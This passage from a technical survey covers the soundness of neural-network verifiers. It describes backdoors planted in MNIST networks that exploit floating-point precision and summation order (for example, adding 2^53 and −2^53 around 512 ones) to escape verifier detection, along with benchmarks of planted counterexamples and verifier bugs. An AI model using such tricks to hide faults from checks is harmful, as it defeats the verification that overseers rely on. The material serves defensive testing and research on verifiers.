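Zombori and colleagues defend against the backdoor by changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion, so that the two huge weights no longer cancel. About half the time, this permanently disables the backdoor. The rest of the time, the backdoor still works but the verifier can detect it. In one network where it still worked, MIPVerify found the fault on 98.3% of test images. The random changes did not affect the network's accuracy. They don't protect against other numerical attacks, and Zombori and colleagues expect that such attacks exist.

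### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Exact arithmetic would have revealed that backdoor, because the exact sum is 1. The reverse attack uses a network that is safe in exact arithmetic but fails when a computer rounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as exact mathematics, from practical soundness, which concerns the outputs it can produce once deployed. They prove that common methods of bounding a network's output can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

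Four backdoors were added to the same MNIST network. One responds to whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and the other three respond to the order in which it adds numbers. In Order3, the hardest of these, a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53. In that order the result is 512. If 2^53 comes first and −2^53 last, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0. A verifier that adds in the written order gets exactly 512 and misses the possible result of 0.

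Szász and colleagues ran the order-based networks in eight deployments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten images. An active backdoor reduced accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images.

| Backdoor | Deployments where it was active | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | All with the chosen precision | 10 of 10 |
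| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

All the verifiers caught Order1 because their allowance for rounding included the harmful value. None of the eight deployments triggered Order3, so missing it is a failure only if a verifier must cover every possible order. Szász and colleagues defend that standard because it is hard to know which orders a complex system might use. The precision and Order2 results are stronger evidence because the verifiers missed errors that occurred in actual runs.

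These networks were all designed to deceive, and such large failures are much less likely to happen by accident in ordinary networks. When Zombori and colleagues slightly disturbed the weights of the MNIST network without its backdoor, MIPVerify's results hardly changed. But anyone certifying a network from an untrusted supplier can't assume that such failures are unlikely.

If the deployed system always adds numbers in the same known order, a verifier can use that order and the same precision, rounding its bounds outwards. This makes simple interval bounds practically sound. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard.

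With one library on a graphics processor, the Order1 network failed on single images but worked on batches of ten. The forward pass used to check a counterexample should therefore use the same software, hardware, precision and batch size as the deployed system. If the output varies between runs, one wrong output is enough to confirm a failure, but one correct output doesn't rule one out.

### Planted counterexamples

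Besides deliberate attacks, ordinary programming errors in verifiers are a reason to doubt a proof. These errors are hard to spot when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that it had proved every instance in a set of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, but the results later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks to have counterexamples chosen in advance. For each test input, they picked a point near the edge of the perturbation region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while also training it to withstand PGD attacks elsewhere in the region. Correcting one attack tended to undo earlier corrections, so they kept training on the perturbations from the last 300 rounds.

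The benchmark includes only the planted counterexamples that PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and a set of other strong attacks failed to find. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks examined, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from correctly classified inputs, so the misclassified areas were probably tiny. The benchmark also includes instances with no planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume every instance is unsafe.

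Any proof that an instance is robust is false if the instance contains a planted counterexample. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Zhou and colleagues report for each network.

| Verifier | False proofs | Instances supported |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 206 |
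| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both use the auto_LiRPA library, which silently computed wrong bounds for average-pooling layers when the window moved by a distance other than its own width. The library's developers have fixed this. Agreement between the two tools was weak evidence because they shared the faulty code. The cause in Marabou is unknown, though its developers suspect a problem in how it works with an outside solver.

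A tool can also avoid false proofs by proving very little. PyRAT proved 25% of the ordinary instances for networks with one convolutional layer, and α,β-CROWN proved 45% when splitting on neurons. The verifiers rarely found the planted counterexamples either, so most instances ended with no answer.

The 2025 competition included another test with known answers, built by translating 100 logic puzzles into networks. Half of the puzzles have a solution and half don't. The translation is much like the one Katz and colleagues used to prove that verification is hard. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA got all 100 right, while SobolBox got 33 wrong.

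### Robust networks and false alarms

Troxell and colleagues tested whether verifiers report false counterexamples, using VeriStress-GT, a set of 225 instances designed to have no counterexample. Marabou reported counterexamples for five instances, NeuralSAT for two and nnenum for one. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT reported none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false reports to numerical tolerances.

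Troxell and colleagues built a family of instances that makes such errors likely. For each network, they computed the exact radius, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes another class's score equal the original class's. They then set the perturbation region to between 50% and 99.99% of that radius. At 99.9%, several verifiers reported counterexamples that shouldn't exist.

The labels in this family are less certain than in most others because the exact radius comes from an optimisation solver. The labels in another family, of polynomial networks, rely on a numerical search from 50 starting points to check that no counterexample exists. Together these two families make up 53 of the 225 instances. The other labels follow from mathematical arguments about how the networks are built.

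Troxell and colleagues also made the region larger than the exact radius, so that a counterexample had to exist. This exposed a bug in a verifier they don't name. To answer a robustness query, a verifier checks each rival class in turn, and a counterexample for any of them shows that the network isn't robust. In one preliminary step, this verifier kept only the result for the last class, so it could report a proof of robustness after finding that an earlier class could win. Its developers have fixed the bug.

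### Checking a proof

A false counterexample is usually easy to expose with a forward pass, but a false proof is harder to detect because it is a claim about every input in the region. Running a second verifier may take hours and may repeat the same mistake, as the average-pooling bug showed. A failed attack is also weak evidence that the proof is correct, as the planted counterexamples showed.

A proof certificate makes this check easier by recording the verifier's reasoning in a form that a separate program can check. For the two-neuron network with x between −0.5 and 0.5, the certificate could consist of the relaxation's two upper lines. The checker doesn't have to search for these lines. It only confirms that each one lies on or above its ReLU over that range, then adds them to get the bound of 0.5 on the output. But when a verifier splits a query into thousands of cases, the certificate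 needs an argument for each case, so checking it can still take far longer than a forward pass.

Zhou and colleagues note that existing verifiers of this kind produce certificates only for their own proofs, so these verifiers can't be used to test other tools. Kaulen and colleagues have a long-term goal of requiring certificates from every competitor. Checking a certificate could have exposed the average-pooling bug if the checker had its own correct description of that layer. It could have exposed the backdoors that depend on numerical precision or the order of operations only if the certificate also covered the deployed system's arithmetic.
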